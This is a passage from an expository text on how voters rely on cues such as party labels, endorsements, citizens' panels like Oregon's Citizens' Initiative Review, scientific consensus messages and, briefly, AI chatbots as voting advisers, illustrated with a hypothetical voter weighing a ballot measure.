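| Party | Learning a candidate's positions one by one | The candidate departs from the party on some issues |
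| Ideology | The same, using a label such as "liberal" | The voter takes a moderate for a liberal |
| Endorsements | Comparing the candidates on everything a group cares about | The group had a different reason from the one the voter assumes |
| Polls | Studying candidates with little chance | The voter settles for an acceptable front-runner and misses a better candidate |
| Appearance | Finding out about a candidate's character | One striking image outweighs everything else |

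The 657 participants were aged 18 to 84, and none were in college. Labels such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scrolled down a computer screen, six at a time. Clicking a label opened the information behind it, but the other labels kept moving, so reading one item meant missing others. Occasionally a 20-second advertisement filled the screen. Participants voted in a primary, usually after 22 minutes, and then in a general election after another 12.

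Lau and Redlawsk used a computer record of every click to measure how much participants used each shortcut. They looked at how early a participant opened the relevant items, how many of the available ones she opened, and what share of her reading they made up. By these measures, more than nine in ten participants used each shortcut at least a little, but people clicking at random would have opened a similar mix of items, which weakens the evidence. Better evidence is that participants who relied on ideology or endorsements were more accurate about where candidates stood on issues they had not read about, which suggests that they inferred these positions from the cues.

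The main result comes from an analysis of 254 votes in the primary. Heavy use of party, ideology and endorsements went with a 20-point higher chance of a correct vote among politically expert participants, but an almost 21-point lower chance among novices. Lau and Redlawsk's explanation is that experts learn a great deal from a word like "liberal" and novices very little. Expertise also made little difference among participants who didn't use these shortcuts.

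Relying on party labels could also mislead experts. In one experiment, some participants faced an opposing candidate who was very liberal on some issues and very conservative on others. Heavy use of the party label raised experts' chance of a correct vote from 55% to 81% when the candidate was typical of the party, and lowered it from 77% to 58% when the candidate was not.

The design leaves room for other explanations. Participants chose what to click, so novices may have opened more labels because they were already confused. Lau and Redlawsk also based the standard for a correct vote on the topics a participant had looked up for at least two candidates, so reading habits affected both the use of shortcuts and which vote counted as correct. And in a primary, the candidates a voter chooses among all share a party, so time spent on party labels there was largely wasted. That can't fully explain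 the contrast between experts and novices, which also appeared in the general election. Unlike the participants, real voters have months to decide and can ask a friend.

### Does a shortcut need an expert?

The survey evidence is divided. Lau and colleagues found that in the elections from 1988 to 2004, political knowledge made almost no difference to whether people without a party voted correctly. Among strong partisans, the predicted chance of a correct vote rose from 27% for the least knowledgeable to 62% for the most knowledgeable. The lower figure is worse than a coin toss and hard to reconcile with an overall average of 75%, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

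Bower-Bir and D'Amico estimate that in the four elections from 1996 to 2008, voting by party raised the chance of a correct vote by about 40 percentage points for both the least and the most knowledgeable voters. Going by the candidates' personal qualities added about 20 points, again at every level of knowledge. They think a simple rule should work this way. Knowing more about politics, such as who chairs a Senate committee, doesn't help a Democrat follow the rule of voting for the Democrat.

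Their measure of party voting has a serious flaw, though. It gave a score of zero to anyone who had voted against her party, so it already included the vote it was supposed to explain. The standard for a correct vote also gave credit for matching the voter's party. Much of the 40 points may therefore come from the overlap between the two measures, which could also hide a real difference between experts and novices.

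Even if Bower-Bir and D'Amico are right, less knowledgeable voters are at a disadvantage. They were more likely to go by the candidates' personal qualities, the shortcut that helped half as much. Bartels describes research in which candidates who looked competent in photographs won more often, and their advantage was largest among less informed voters.

Studying harder may not help these voters. In *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice* (2005), Redlawsk and Lau used the same kind of mock campaign to compare ways of deciding. The textbook method, in which a voter gathers as much information as possible about every candidate and weighs the good against the bad, was usually the least likely to produce a correct vote. Simpler methods did better in a campaign with more information than anyone could absorb.

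Supplying more cues is not enough either. Lau and Redlawsk considered printing candidates' photographs and the endorsements of a dozen groups on the ballot, but warned that this would mainly help people who already knew about politics and might harm the rest. Weaker students in Boudreau's experiments did benefit a great deal from a trustworthy endorser, but the experimenter had explained what the endorser stood to gain. If the ballot listed only the names of a dozen endorsers beside Measure 12, Rosa would have to work out for herself what each one stood to gain.

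## Citizens' panels that advise other voters

Rosa would have less to work out if the advice on Measure 12 came from people like her who had nothing to gain from her vote. Such advice could come from a *minipublic*, a small group of citizens, chosen largely by lot, who study an issue and report on it. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics*, observe that most experiments of this kind have influenced neither policy nor public opinion. The Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon in 2010, has a better chance of reaching voters because its panel's findings appear in the official pamphlet the state sends to every registered voter. Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, identify this link between a small panel and the whole electorate as the review's distinguishing feature.

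### Five days on one ballot measure

Oregon's legislature approved the review in 2009 as a trial. The law called for panels of 18 to 24 registered voters, representative of the state, to meet for five consecutive days. A non-profit organisation, Healthy Democracy Oregon, ran the first two panels in August 2010. Gastil and Knobloch observed both panels and surveyed voters until election day for their *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (2010).

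The first panel studied Measure 73, which would raise the minimum sentence for repeat offenders in certain sex crimes from 100 months to 300 and require at least 90 days in jail for a third drunk-driving offence. The state expected it to cost $1.4 million in the first year and $18 million to $29 million a year by the fifth. The second panel studied Measure 74, which would have set up a licensed supply system for medical marijuana.

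On Monday the panellists learned how the process worked. On Tuesday advocates for and against the measure made their cases and answered each other. On Wednesday the panel questioned witnesses it had picked from a list drawn up by the staff with suggestions from both sides. The advocates made their closing arguments on Thursday, and the panellists spent the rest of that day and Friday writing. After most presentations they split into small groups to pick out the main claims and draft questions about them.

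A claim went into the "Key Findings" only if at least 14 panellists judged it both accurate and relevant. They voted on touch pads so that nobody would feel pressured by a show of hands. The measure's supporters and opponents on the panel then each wrote the case for their side. Each side checked the other's draft, the staff and researchers checked both, and they caught one large numerical error.

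Advocates of Measure 73 claimed that every $1 spent on imprisonment saves the state $4. They gave no source, and a chart shown later in the week put the saving at $1.03. The three panellists writing the case in favour left the claim out because they could not show that it was true, a precaution that a campaign would have had little reason to take.

*Deliberative Mini-publics Facilitating Voter Knowledge and Judgement* (Setälä, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) describes a later, four-day version that ends in a one-page statement of the key findings and the three most important arguments on each side. The 2010 statement also reported how the panellists would vote, but later versions leave this out.

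### Why a voter might trust the panel

A panel should do well on both tests in *The Democratic Dilemma*, knowledge and common interests. After a week of hearings, the panellists know far more than Rosa does. Organisers draw them by lot from the same electorate, so neither the power company nor the consumer association can choose them, and most stand to gain or lose about as much from the result as other residents do. Rosa can understand all this without looking up anyone's donors.

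Warren and Gastil argue in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship* that panels could help citizens decide whom to trust, since institutions often give them little help with this. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to deferring to such a panel, however reliable it is.

Even a panel that represents the electorate perfectly may be a poor guide for an individual voter. Suppose a panel matches the electorate exactly, and every member ends the week with the opinion he or she would hold with full information. If the panel divides 21 to 3, a randomly chosen voter who copies the majority has an 87.5% chance of voting as she would have after the same week of study. If it divides 13 to 11, her chance is 54%, barely better than a coin toss. On Measure 73, only three of the two dozen panellists ended up in favour, so the majority's verdict was a useful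 guide. On Measure 74 they split almost evenly, so copying the majority would have been nearly useless, even though the panel had worked just as hard.

Two dozen people are also a small sample. If the informed electorate were evenly divided, a panel of 24 would split 14 to 10 or wider more than half the time. A split of 21 to 3 or wider would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 panels. These odds apply only if panellists make up their minds independently, but they all hear the same witnesses, and a persuasive but mistaken witness could sway most of them.

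The panel is therefore an *intermediary*, a cue-giver that passes on a judgement based on analysis by someone or something else. The panellists on Measure 73 spent a week asking where the estimates of the cost of longer sentences came from, but they did not make those estimates themselves.

### What the statement did to support for Measure 73

Gastil and Knobloch tested the effect of the statement in an online experiment during the last two weeks of the campaign. They took people who had neither voted nor opened the pamphlet and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw nothing, another saw the letter that introduces the pamphlet, a third saw the official summary and cost estimate, and the fourth saw the panel's statement on Measure 73. Everyone then said whether they would vote Yes, would vote No, or had not decided.

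Among people who had decided how to vote, 66% to 69% of the first three groups intended to vote Yes, compared with about 40% of those who had read the panel's statement. This is a very large effect for one page of text, but the percentages exclude undecided people, who made up more than half of the group that read the statement. The table combines the two results to show roughly how 100 people in each group would have answered.

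| Shown before the question | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the introductory letter | 38 | 18 | 44 |
| Official summary and cost estimate | 49 | 25 | 26 |
| Panel's statement | 18 | 27 | 55 |

Those who read the statement included 20 fewer Yes voters, 9 more No voters and 11 more undecided voters than people who saw nothing useful. So the statement led slightly more people to become undecided about a measure that sounded good than to oppose it. Two thirds of those who read the official summary felt they had enough information to vote well, compared with fewer than half of those who read the panel's statement, although the statement told them more about the measure's weaknesses.

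The researchers had interviewed some of the same people in August. Of those who opposed the measure then, 93% still did, whether or not they had read the statement. Of the early supporters, 71% of those who read the statement stayed in favour, compared with 88% of those who had not. The gap between readers and non-readers was widest among people who had been undecided in August. Of those who had since made up their minds, 78% of those who read the statement opposed the measure, compared with 47% of those who had not.

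Readers thus moved in the same direction as the panellists, most of whom had arrived undecided and left strongly opposed. This is encouraging by the emulation standard, since a few minutes' reading brought people closer to the view that voters like them reached after five days. It falls short of proof, because some readers whom the statement turned against the measure might have come to support it if they had attended the hearings.

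Measure 73 still passed, with 57% of the vote. In Gastil and Knobloch's reconstruction, which they present as a plausible approximation, support was about 66% among the 60% of voters who never noticed the statement and about 35% among the 20% who read it thoroughly. If so, the panel reduced support for the measure by around nine points. The share of voters who read the statement matters as much as its effect on each reader. If everyone had read it thoroughly and reacted in the same way, the measure would have failed badly.

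### Copying the verdict or learning from the reasons

Voters might copy a panel's verdict, as they would copy an endorsement, or they might use its facts and arguments to make up their own minds. No panellist knows that Rosa's mother uses a dialysis machine, so a reason that persuaded most of them may not apply to Rosa. She can notice this only if she considers the panel's facts and arguments herself.

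The 2010 statement allowed both routes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The telephone survey is better evidence. Even in the final week, just over half of those who had read the statement said they didn't know which side the panel had taken. Most of those who tried to recall its vote got it wrong, and most said it made no difference to them. These answers come from small groups, and a voter can use a cue and then forget it, but the answers still suggest that copying was not widespread.

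Readers did seem to remember some of the statement, which reported that longer mandatory sentences had not proved a significant deterrent. Among voters who had not read it, 61% rejected the idea that such sentences deter little or no crime, compared with 41% of those who had read it. Readers were also more likely to accept the other side's point that mandatory sentences reduce violent crime by keeping offenders locked up.

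Measure 74 fits neither route well. The panel narrowly favoured it, and the beliefs that became more common among readers, such as that the measure would pay for itself, all counted in its favour. Yet readers were less likely than comparable non-readers to support it. Perhaps a page of arguments on both sides makes any proposal look riskier, which would produce the "defensive no" that Bowler and Donovan describe. Or the readers may have been more sceptical to begin with, since they had chosen to read the page. The estimate is also based on only 113 voters.

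The evidence that people learn from these statements is much stronger than the evidence about how they vote. Gastil et al. (2023) pooled survey experiments from 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018, in which 10,872 registered voters judged 82 factual claims. Reading the statement improved voters' knowledge, and more so among those with greater faith in this kind of discussion. The study found little sign of *directional motivated reasoning*, the habit of accepting facts that suit one's side and rejecting those that don't. According to Setälä and colleagues, an earlier paper by Már and Gastil found that a statement could counteract such reasoning. These findings agree with the experiments on party leaders, in which partisans took in arguments that their leader opposed.

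In the 2010 survey, 58% of readers who knew a lot about politics said that a statement had made them consider something new, compared with 37% of those who knew little. In Boudreau's experiments, by contrast, weaker students gained most from a trustworthy endorser. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics* (2025) is more reassuring. In its experiments on 13 panels, with over 10,000 people, gains in knowledge were similar across many groups. They were slightly smaller for racial and ethnic minorities and some income brackets, and people's earlier knowledge of the policy did not explain these differences. The larger study deserves more weight on who can learn from a statement, but it can't show who would read one without a researcher's request.

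Verdicts can influence opinion when people hear the verdict itself. Setälä and colleagues summarise work by Ingham and Levin on panels that announce a position on a ballot measure, which found that the verdict mainly influenced independents, who are less likely to take their lead from a party. In *Mini-publics and public opinion*, Boulianne (2017) ran two surveys of 400 people each and told some respondents about a minipublic. Hearing about it changed support for some policies but not others. In both surveys, the people who heard about it also felt more able to influence politics.

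The data suggest that readers learned from the review rather than copying the panel's vote. Leaving out the vote, as later versions do, probably loses little for people who read the page, but people who won't read it lose the panel's verdict. A 21–3 vote fits in a headline and would have served many of them well, whereas readers recalled spending an average of 11 minutes on the pages about each measure.

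### Trials in Finland and Switzerland

Setälä and colleagues tried the format in Korsholm, a Finnish municipality of about 19,000 people, before a March 2019 referendum on merging with the neighbouring city of Vaasa. This was a harder case than a sentencing law because Swedish speakers, about 70% of residents, would become a minority after a merger, and the debate had grown so bitter that it led to threats.

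The researchers wrote to 1,400 adults and offered €500 for taking part. Of the 320 who replied, 73 volunteered. The jury of 21 people met over two weekends and worked in both languages. Most sessions were private to protect the jurors from pressure in a small community. The jury unanimously approved a statement with key facts and arguments on both sides but no recommendation.

Before publishing the jury's statement, the researchers posted it with a questionnaire to 500 randomly chosen residents and sent another 500 the questionnaire alone. In the first group 97 people replied, and in the second 77. Those who had the statement scored 3.4 points higher on a 40-point scale of factual knowledge. Someone could gain that much by moving from "don't know" to a fairly confident right answer on three or four of the ten questions. The group with the statement also trusted the jury more, by 1.1 points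 out of 10, felt more competent to decide, and reported thinking more about other people's views of the merger.

These gains may overstate the statement's effect. People filling in the questionnaire at home could look up the answers on the page that came with it, and the test did not measure what they remembered on voting day. Fewer than one in five people replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested.

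Christensen, Leino and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge, Trust or Perspectives*, used the same experiment to compare three explanations for the statement's effect on voting intentions: people learned facts, they trusted the jury and followed its lead, or they considered the matter from other people's point of view. The statement increased knowledge, trust in the jury and consideration of other people's views, but only the increase in knowledge was linked to a change in how people meant to vote. The University of Turku's *An increase in knowledge changed voting intentions in the referendum* adds that people who had been unsure moved mostly towards voting against the merger.

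This is the most direct evidence for the learning route, but it is not decisive. The researchers randomised who received the statement but not who learned from it or came to trust the jury, so some other difference between respondents could explain the link. The jury also made no recommendation, so people who trusted it had no verdict to copy. In the referendum, 61% voted against the merger, and the municipal council then rejected it.

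Demoscan's *Citizens' panel in Sion (Valais, Switzerland), November 2019* describes a Swiss trial of the format before a national vote. Twenty randomly selected voters spent two weekends on a popular initiative about affordable housing and wrote two pages of key facts and arguments. Every voter in Sion received them a month before the vote in February 2020. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of such projects, the organisers hoped to improve understanding and raise turnout. Switzerland holds enough votes to use such panels often, but a statement sent to a single town can hardly affect a national result.

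### Readers, money and evidence

In the last week of the 2010 campaign, only 42% of likely Oregon voters were at least somewhat aware of the review. Yet about two thirds of those who had already voted said they had read its page on Measure 73. The two groups were not identical, but the mismatch suggests that some people mistook another page of the pamphlet for the review's. In later Oregon surveys summarised by Setälä and colleagues, awareness ranged from 42% to 55% and readership from 29% to 44%.

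The share who said they had read the statement was higher in Korsholm, at 76%. Every voter there received it separately in the post, and the whole municipality was arguing about the question it covered. This figure is probably too high as well, since only about a quarter of the people surveyed responded, and more of them claimed to have read the statement than to be somewhat or very aware of the jury that wrote it.

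Even voters who notice a panel don't necessarily trust it. In survey experiments in three American states, Már and Gastil found that people were on average uncertain or leaned towards distrust. Trust was higher among people of colour, the poor and the young. In Korsholm, the jury's trust score averaged 5.5 out of 10, below independent experts at 6.2 but slightly above local media and the politicians on both sides. Local newspapers had questioned some jurors' close ties to the campaign for the merger. Drawing jurors at random doesn't fully remove this problem, because organisers can only seat people who volunteer, and in Korsholm only about one in twenty of those invited did.

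Money limits how many measures panels can review. Healthy Democracy Oregon could afford only two reviews in 2010, so it had to choose among the measures on the ballot. Gastil and Knobloch warned that if reviews appear only for some measures, voters won't know whether to look for one. Whoever picks the measures also gains some influence over the results, since a review that raises doubts can reduce a measure's support while an unreviewed measure keeps its support. Gastil and Knobloch recommended choosing measures by published criteria, such as how uncertain voters are and how much public money is at stake.

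The panellists also depend on evidence that others bring them. In 2010 most of it came from the advocates, who sometimes cited studies without supplying them. One member of the Measure 73 panel worried about getting "just small bits of info" taken out of context. The rules could also keep a panel's views from reaching voters. A large majority of that panel wanted to tell voters that the measure wrongly combined two unrelated subjects, sex crimes and drunk driving. They saved this objection for a section that could not contain anything for or against the measure, so voters never read the objection.

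Gastil and Knobloch graded the panels' work mostly A or B. Their lowest mark, a B−, went to the Measure 73 panel's discussion of the values at stake. That discussion matters for anyone using the statement, because two voters who agree on what longer sentences cost and prevent may still disagree about whether they are worth it. Gastil had proposed something like the review ten years earlier, so he was not a detached judge, but the randomised experiment depends much less on the researchers' opinions than the grades do.

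On Measure 12, a panel could ask the power company and the consumer association where their forecasts of household bills came from, and drop any figure that neither could support. But if both sides produced detailed forecasts that disagreed, two dozen people could not rebuild the models in a week to find out which was right, so they would have to decide which experts to believe.

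## Scientific consensus as a guide for voters

Anyone who must choose between two detailed forecasts faces what the philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/2-expert problem. Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and the listener can't settle the matter herself. Suppose the consumer association's economist expects Measure 12 to lower Rosa's monthly bill by $8, while the power company's economist expects it to raise the bill by $4. Rosa can't forecast electricity prices, but she may still have good reasons to believe one economist over the other.

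### Signs that a layperson can use

Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Rosa can't check most steps in the economists' arguments, but she can watch a debate between them. If one economist has an answer to every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, even if Rosa can't assess the answers. Speed and polish are weaker signs, because a speaker can be coached in both.

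Credentials show that other experts judged someone competent. In the terms of *The Democratic Dilemma*, they are evidence of knowledge, while an expert's funding is evidence about common interests. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows only who funded each study has good reason to give more weight to the non-profit ones, although the gap doesn't prove bias, since companies may mainly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. Checking funding helps Rosa less, because both of her economists work for a side.

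An expert's track record may be the best evidence of how far to trust her. In 2000, only a specialist could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. So people without any training can check an expert's old predictions to judge how far to trust her new ones. If she has a good record, people also have some reason to trust those she trained or vouches for.

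Suppose one of Rosa's economists was right about nine of the last ten yes-or-no questions on electricity prices. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 1% of the time. But among 100 people tossing coins, about one would have such a record, and a campaign could look for that person. Records are more convincing when the questions had many possible answers, as when engineers worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. Goldman admits that novices seldom know the records of the experts in front of them, and calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

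### Anderson's tests

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic. She argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can judge whom to trust on a scientific question, and whether the trustworthy people agree. Her tests cover expertise, honesty and responsibility. She ranks expertise on an eight-step scale from laypeople to leaders of the field, with scientists from other fields fairly low. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and misleading statistics. She judges responsibility by whether people answer their critics and submit their work to other experts.

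This last test needs less knowledge than it seems to. Anderson imagines a critic who claims that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the critic hasn't answered the palaeontologist. If the critic had instead objected, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles, the objection would have responded to the evidence, and the listener could not have rejected it for failing to answer.

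Anderson tried her tests on climate change, using only the first few results of a simple web search and the pages they linked to. One survey of published papers found that 75% endorsed human-caused climate change or took it for granted, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. In a survey of climatologists who actively publish on the subject, 97% agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. A petition on the other side had 31,072 signatures, but only about 1,400 signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those 1,400, it found one active researcher and six people who would no longer sign.

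But climate change is an unusually easy case. Scientists have studied it for decades, other researchers have counted their opinions, and volunteers have summarised the counts on Wikipedia. For Measure 12, perhaps half a dozen people have modelled household bills, and nobody has surveyed them. Campaigns can also imitate the signs of expertise. The petition's organisers sent out a report that looked like an article from a prestigious journal, with a fake volume number.

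Not everyone who could apply these tests does so. In 2010, only half of Americans thought most scientists believed global warming was occurring, down from 65% in 2006. Anderson partly blames news reports that balance scientists against sceptics. In one analysis, nearly 60% of climate articles in two leading American newspapers suggested uncertainty about whether warming exists or what causes it, compared with 9% in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland.

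### The gateway belief model

If voters won't look up how far scientists agree, someone could tell them. According to the *gateway belief model*, people who learn that scientists agree raise their estimate of that agreement. This makes them somewhat more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and to worry about it. These changes then slightly increase support for action. Perceived agreement is called a gateway because the later changes depend on it.

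Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups saw a version of the message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and a control group saw unrelated material. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

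The later steps were much smaller. On a scale of 0 to 100, each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief in climate change and 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it. Multiplying the model's coefficients along every path from the message to support for action gives a rise in support of about half a point out of 100.

The legal scholar Kahan, in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, re-analysed the data and argued that the experiment had not shown even this. The published averages for beliefs and support combined people who saw the message with people who didn't. When Kahan separated them, the two groups differed by 1.3 points in their belief in climate change and 2.5 points in their support for action, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The later links in the model were therefore only correlations. People who raised their estimates of agreement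 also tended to change other answers, but the message may not have caused those other changes.

Kahan was right that the comparison between groups was missing, but that comparison could not have settled the question. The comparison group had only about 100 people, so the margin of error on support was about 4.5 points either way, too wide to detect or rule out a half-point effect. In their reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach maintained that the message had influenced key beliefs and cited a much larger replication.

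### Large effects on perceived agreement, small effects on policy

*The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) describes the replication in full. It had 6,301 American participants, half of whom saw the message. The researchers asked about climate change before and after the message, and to hide their purpose they also asked about the Apple Watch and drunk driving. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 10,527 people on six continents. The table shows the effect of the 97% message in standard deviations.

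| Outcome | United States | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The American study measured how much each person's answers changed, while the 27-country study mainly compared answers after the message, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Both show a large effect on what people think scientists believe, a small effect on what people believe themselves, and an even smaller effect on what they want done. The effect on support in the American study was roughly equal to one person in twelve moving up one step on a seven-point scale, and in the 27-country study it was indistinguishable from zero.

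Većkalov and colleagues' samples were mostly urban and university-educated, but their results fit earlier work. They cite two meta-analyses, which found an effect of 0.56 on perceived agreement and about 0.1 on personal beliefs and worry. One of these found that messages about climate change, including those about consensus, had no effect on support for action. A newer meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), combined nine studies totaling 12,975 people and found that support rose. These findings are compatible if the true effect is slightly above zero, since most studies would not detect it. An effect that small could still decide a very close referendum, but only if it lasted until people voted.

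The effect of a consensus message may not last. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which such a message made people more confident that humans cause climate change, but the difference had disappeared six months later. Even the large effect on perceived agreement may be partly an artefact, because some people may only have been repeating the number they were shown. In the 2015 experiment, nearly a third of the people who had just read "97%" gave exactly that number as their own estimate.

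Voters are more likely to learn of a scientific consensus from the news than from a researcher's plain statement. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put a message about the consensus on climate change in a news article and tested it on 1,048 people. The article raised perceived scientific agreement about as much as a plain statement did, but neither changed other attitudes to climate change.

None of these experiments measured a vote. The American studies asked whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change, and it is easy to answer "more" when the question mentions no cost. The message might well have less effect on votes for a ballot measure that added $10 a month to heating bills.

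### Who counts as an expert

Agreement among experts can guide voters only if voters recognise the same people as experts. Anderson describes an experiment in which Kahan and colleagues classified participants by their ideal of a good society, then showed them photographs of supposed authors on climate science, each with strong academic credentials and a quotation about climate risk. When the author called the risk high, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same author called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

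Kahan explains this by *cultural cognition*, the tendency of people to accept or reject factual claims according to how well the claims fit their values. Someone who dislikes regulation has a motive to doubt a scientist whose findings would justify more of it. On this account, people do want to follow the experts, but people with different values disagree about who the experts are and what they think.

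The result has another possible explanation. Suppose Rosa is 90% sure climate change is dangerous. She thinks a stranger with impressive credentials is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a pretender who guesses. If he says climate change is dangerous, she should raise the chance that he is a real expert from 50% to 62%. If he says it is harmless, she should lower it to 26%. A neighbour who is 90% sure it is harmless should do the reverse. Both can follow this rule without consulting their values. As with party labels, the experiment can't easily distinguish motivated reasoning from an ordinary use of earlier beliefs.

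The same example shows why a consensus might persuade people who would dismiss a single expert. One expert who called climate change harmless would lower Rosa's confidence in the danger only from 90% to 79%. Three experts who reached that view independently would lower it to 41%.

The consensus experiments support this more hopeful view. In the American replication, conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, though they had more room to, since they started at 62% and liberals at 76%. Većkalov and colleagues likewise found larger changes among people on the right and people with less trust in climate scientists, again probably because their first estimates were lower. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that people find it less threatening to revise their view of what scientists believe than to revise their own political outlook.

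But Kahan cites one study in which the message backfired among Americans who strongly favoured free markets, and another, by Bolsen and Druckman, in which it backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite the second study, as support for the gateway model. The large experiments make a general backfire unlikely, but they mostly show that people will accept a figure for how many scientists agree. Someone could accept the 97% figure and still think climate scientists are biased.

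### What agreement leaves open

The weak effect on policy is consistent with people taking the evidence into account. A voter may accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a fuel tax because she thinks it would do too little or hurt the wrong people. Anderson herself observes that scientists have no special expertise on value judgements, and that the public may criticise research that builds in bad ones.

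This matters especially for economists, because voters often take their agreement as advice on what to do. Suppose every economist agrees that Measure 12 would save 70 of every 100 households $10 a month and cost the other 30 households $15. The savings total $700 and the losses $450, so the economists recommend a Yes. But the households that lose money are mostly poor, and Rosa thinks a dollar matters twice as much to them. She therefore counts their losses as $900 and votes No. She accepts the economists' estimates and rejects only their assumption that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

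Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union raised the same issue. Van der Linden and colleagues list it among the subjects on which experiments have changed people's estimates of how much experts agree. Most economists expected leaving to make the country poorer. Someone could have believed them and still voted to leave for the sake of national self-government, so a vote to leave does not show that the voter distrusted the forecast. By the emulation standard, a voter made a mistake only if they would have changed sides on learning that the forecast was sound.

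Rosa can use economists' agreement more safely if she asks what they agree about. She has good reason to accept their forecast that bills will fall for most households, because they know more about it than she does. Their advice to vote Yes combines that forecast with a judgement about whose bills matter, and she may know her own values better than they do.

### When experts divide

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. That is good advice for a reader, but a voter can follow it only by leaving the question blank. Voting No out of caution is still a choice, and on some ballot measures the status quo is the riskier option.

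An obvious alternative is to follow the majority of experts. Suppose ten economists judge Measure 12 independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and Rosa initially thinks Yes and No are equally likely to be right. If nine of the economists favour Yes, there is a 96% chance that Yes is right. If only six do, the chance falls to 69%. Goldman warns that even this may be too high. If the six each have only a 55% chance of being right and the four dissenters each have a 70% chance, there is a 90% chance that the dissenters are right. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the experts share a source of error. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes part of Goldman's argument but accepts that relying on the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

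Voters seem to react strongly to disagreement among scientists. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which even a little perceived dissent reduced support for environmental policy. Većkalov and colleagues tested a message adding that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It did not raise belief, worry or support any more than the 97% message alone. The lower figure may have left room for doubt, but people had also guessed it fairly accurately beforehand, so they had little to learn.

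Campaigns can exploit this reaction. In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz advised opponents of climate policy to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". The tactic can work without changing any expert's mind. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes experiments in which people lowered their estimates of scientific agreement after reading sceptical organisations' claims or news reports that gave sceptics too much space.

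Disagreement among economists should matter to Rosa only if it could change her vote. If some expect Measure 12 to save her $3 a month and others $8, they agree that her bill will fall, and she can vote on that basis. If their forecasts range from saving her $8 to costing her $4, she has to decide which economists to trust, or find a reason for her vote that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as her mother's dialysis machine.

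## AI chatbots as voting advisers

Rosa could show the two economists' forecasts to a chatbot and ask which to believe, or ask how to vote on Measure 12. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text. She can question a chatbot at any hour, usually for free, and she can mention her mother's dialysis machine, which no endorsement or citizens' panel takes into account. If the chatbot recommends voting Yes and she follows that advice, the chatbot is her cue-giver.

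### Who asked chatbots about the 2026 midterms

About half of U.S. adults used chatbots in mid-October 2026, but only 8% were using them to find information about the November midterm elections, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of this group looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. Only 40% of the group, or about 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

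More people may have read AI answers without seeking them out. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) asked 1,892 registered voters in May how they expected to learn about candidates. Only 15% thought they were likely to use a chatbot, but 62% expected to use Google Search, which often puts an AI-written summary above its results. Among voters undecided between the parties, who might need advice most, only 9% expected to use a chatbot. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

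Information from a chatbot can easily become advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell Johnson how to vote but could compare the candidates by any criteria Johnson chose. A voter who supplies five criteria and gets back a table with one candidate ahead on four of them has in effect received a recommendation. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the day before the election that some chatbots were also explicitly recommending candidates.

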